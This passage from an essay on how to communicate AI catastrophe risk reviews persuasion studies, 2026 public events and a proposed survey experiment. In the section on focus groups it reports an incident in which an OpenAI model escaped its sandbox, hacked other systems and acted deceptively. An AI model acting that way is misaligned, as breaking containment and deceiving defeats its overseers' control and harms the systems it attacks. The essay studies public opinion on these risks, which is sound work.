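This is the most realistic of the experiments, because the legislators were doing their ordinary work and didn't know anyone was comparing emails. But legislators may click on a story that interests them without agreeing with it. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT and weren't about catastrophe. A legislator in 2026 gets far more messages about AI, so a story that stood out in 2021 might not now.

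Field's survey included a small experiment on AI researchers. Each participant rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four texts. One text was an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook. Another came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes dramatic progress in the near future. The others were an older essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of several technologies and, as a control, a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

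Comparing Russell's undated argument about danger with Aschenbrenner's dated scenario is about as close as anyone has come to testing the two approaches against each other. Concern rose slightly after reading, but this could have been chance, and the four texts produced similar responses. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and with groups that small, only a very large difference would show up reliably. The texts also differ in author, tone and much else besides the date.

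Researchers rated Russell's text as the most convincing. Their written complaints were mostly about extrapolation. One wrote that "you simply cannot do that" with a graph, and gave the example of transistors, which can't keep shrinking forever. This looks like an objection to Aschenbrenner's argument, and an advocate who relies on a forecast with a specific date should expect to hear it from technical audiences. It doesn't apply to an argument that admits the date is unknown, though some of the same researchers would no doubt object to that argument on other grounds.

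Field also explains the lack of change by pointing out that people on each side hold a set of connected beliefs about whether AI is a tool or an agent and whether humans could just switch it off. A five-minute text is unlikely to change all of these beliefs, given that months of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly changed anyone's mind.

### From a warning to an incident

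Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reported on two rounds of focus groups where conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as it went along. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

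Details then came out about an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked other systems and acted deceptively. The AI company Hugging Face was among those involved. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Claims that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

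The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration similarly said that real dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. The focus groups are weaker evidence than a trial, though, because Engagious gives no figures for the size of the effect and changed other parts of the script too. The August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI was making people stupid with the claim that it was dehumanising them. Any of these changes could have helped.

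Participants in the first round supported all six policies, including government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. If these results hold more widely, advocates of such measures may not need to win the argument over whether or when AI could cause extinction.

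### What happened in public in late 2026

A much larger audience soon heard a warning about AI risk, but without experimental controls. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk surged.

This seems to conflict with reading Seismic's ranking as evidence that people ignore warnings of extinction. But a resignation is news partly because someone has given up a valuable job, while a slogan in a survey involves no such sacrifice. In the same month, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies backed him. AI was also visibly improving faster than before. Any of these could have increased attention, which was already rising. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, written in May, noted that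 AI was not yet among the 20 issues most important to Americans, but that in January it was gaining importance faster than any other issue.

The November midterm elections seem more consistent with Seismic's advice. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. But candidates use polls to help choose their subjects, so campaign staff and Seismic may simply have noticed the same worries. The candidates' choice of subjects isn't independent evidence that talking about jobs changes votes.

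According to Transformer's analysis of the results, AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. One party won both houses by wide margins, so a group's success may have depended more on which candidates it backed than on what it said about AI.

To learn more from events like these, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after, and find out what each had heard. Even then, the people who follow news about a resignation at an AI company are not a random sample of the public. Researchers also can't use the autumn's events to separate the effect of naming a date from the effect of sounding confident, because the public heard firm and hedged warnings, with and without dates, all at once.

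### A trial that would separate date from confidence

None of these studies varied the date and the speaker's confidence separately for a catastrophic risk, and there seems to be no published trial that has. It wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four versions of the same short warning:

| | Near date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | "AI that could escape human control will be here by 2030." | "AI that could escape human control will be here by 2050." |
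| **Hedged** | "There is about an even chance that it will be here by 2030, but it could take decades." | "There is about an even chance that it will be here by 2050, but it could come much sooner." |

Everything else would stay the same, including the speaker and the stated one-in-ten chance of disaster if such AI arrives. A fifth group would read that nobody knows when such AI will arrive and that it could take a few years or several decades. A sixth would read something unrelated, so that researchers could see whether any of the warnings worked.

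The experiments should measure more than worry. Participants could also estimate the danger, rate the speaker's credibility, and say separately whether they support safety research and a halt to AI development. Because people are poor judges of what has persuaded them, researchers should also give participants a real choice, such as whether to donate part of their payment to a relevant charity. Half of each group could read a sceptic's reply before answering, since counterarguments seem to have affected answers in the AI Impacts poll.

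The experiment would need a large sample because most of the effects in this field are small. The four main groups would need about 3,100 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between the confident and hedged versions. Testing whether confidence matters more for a near date than for a later one would take about 12,500 people if that difference were also a tenth of a standard deviation. This is slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined.

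A second stage could test what happens after a missed date. Some weeks later, half the participants would learn that the same speaker had earlier made a wrong forecast about what AI would be able to do by now. They would then rate that speaker again, along with a different speaker who warns about AI but has never named a year. If the second speaker's rating also fell, that would provide some direct evidence, which is lacking so far, for Ord's fear that one person's failed prediction discredits everyone else.
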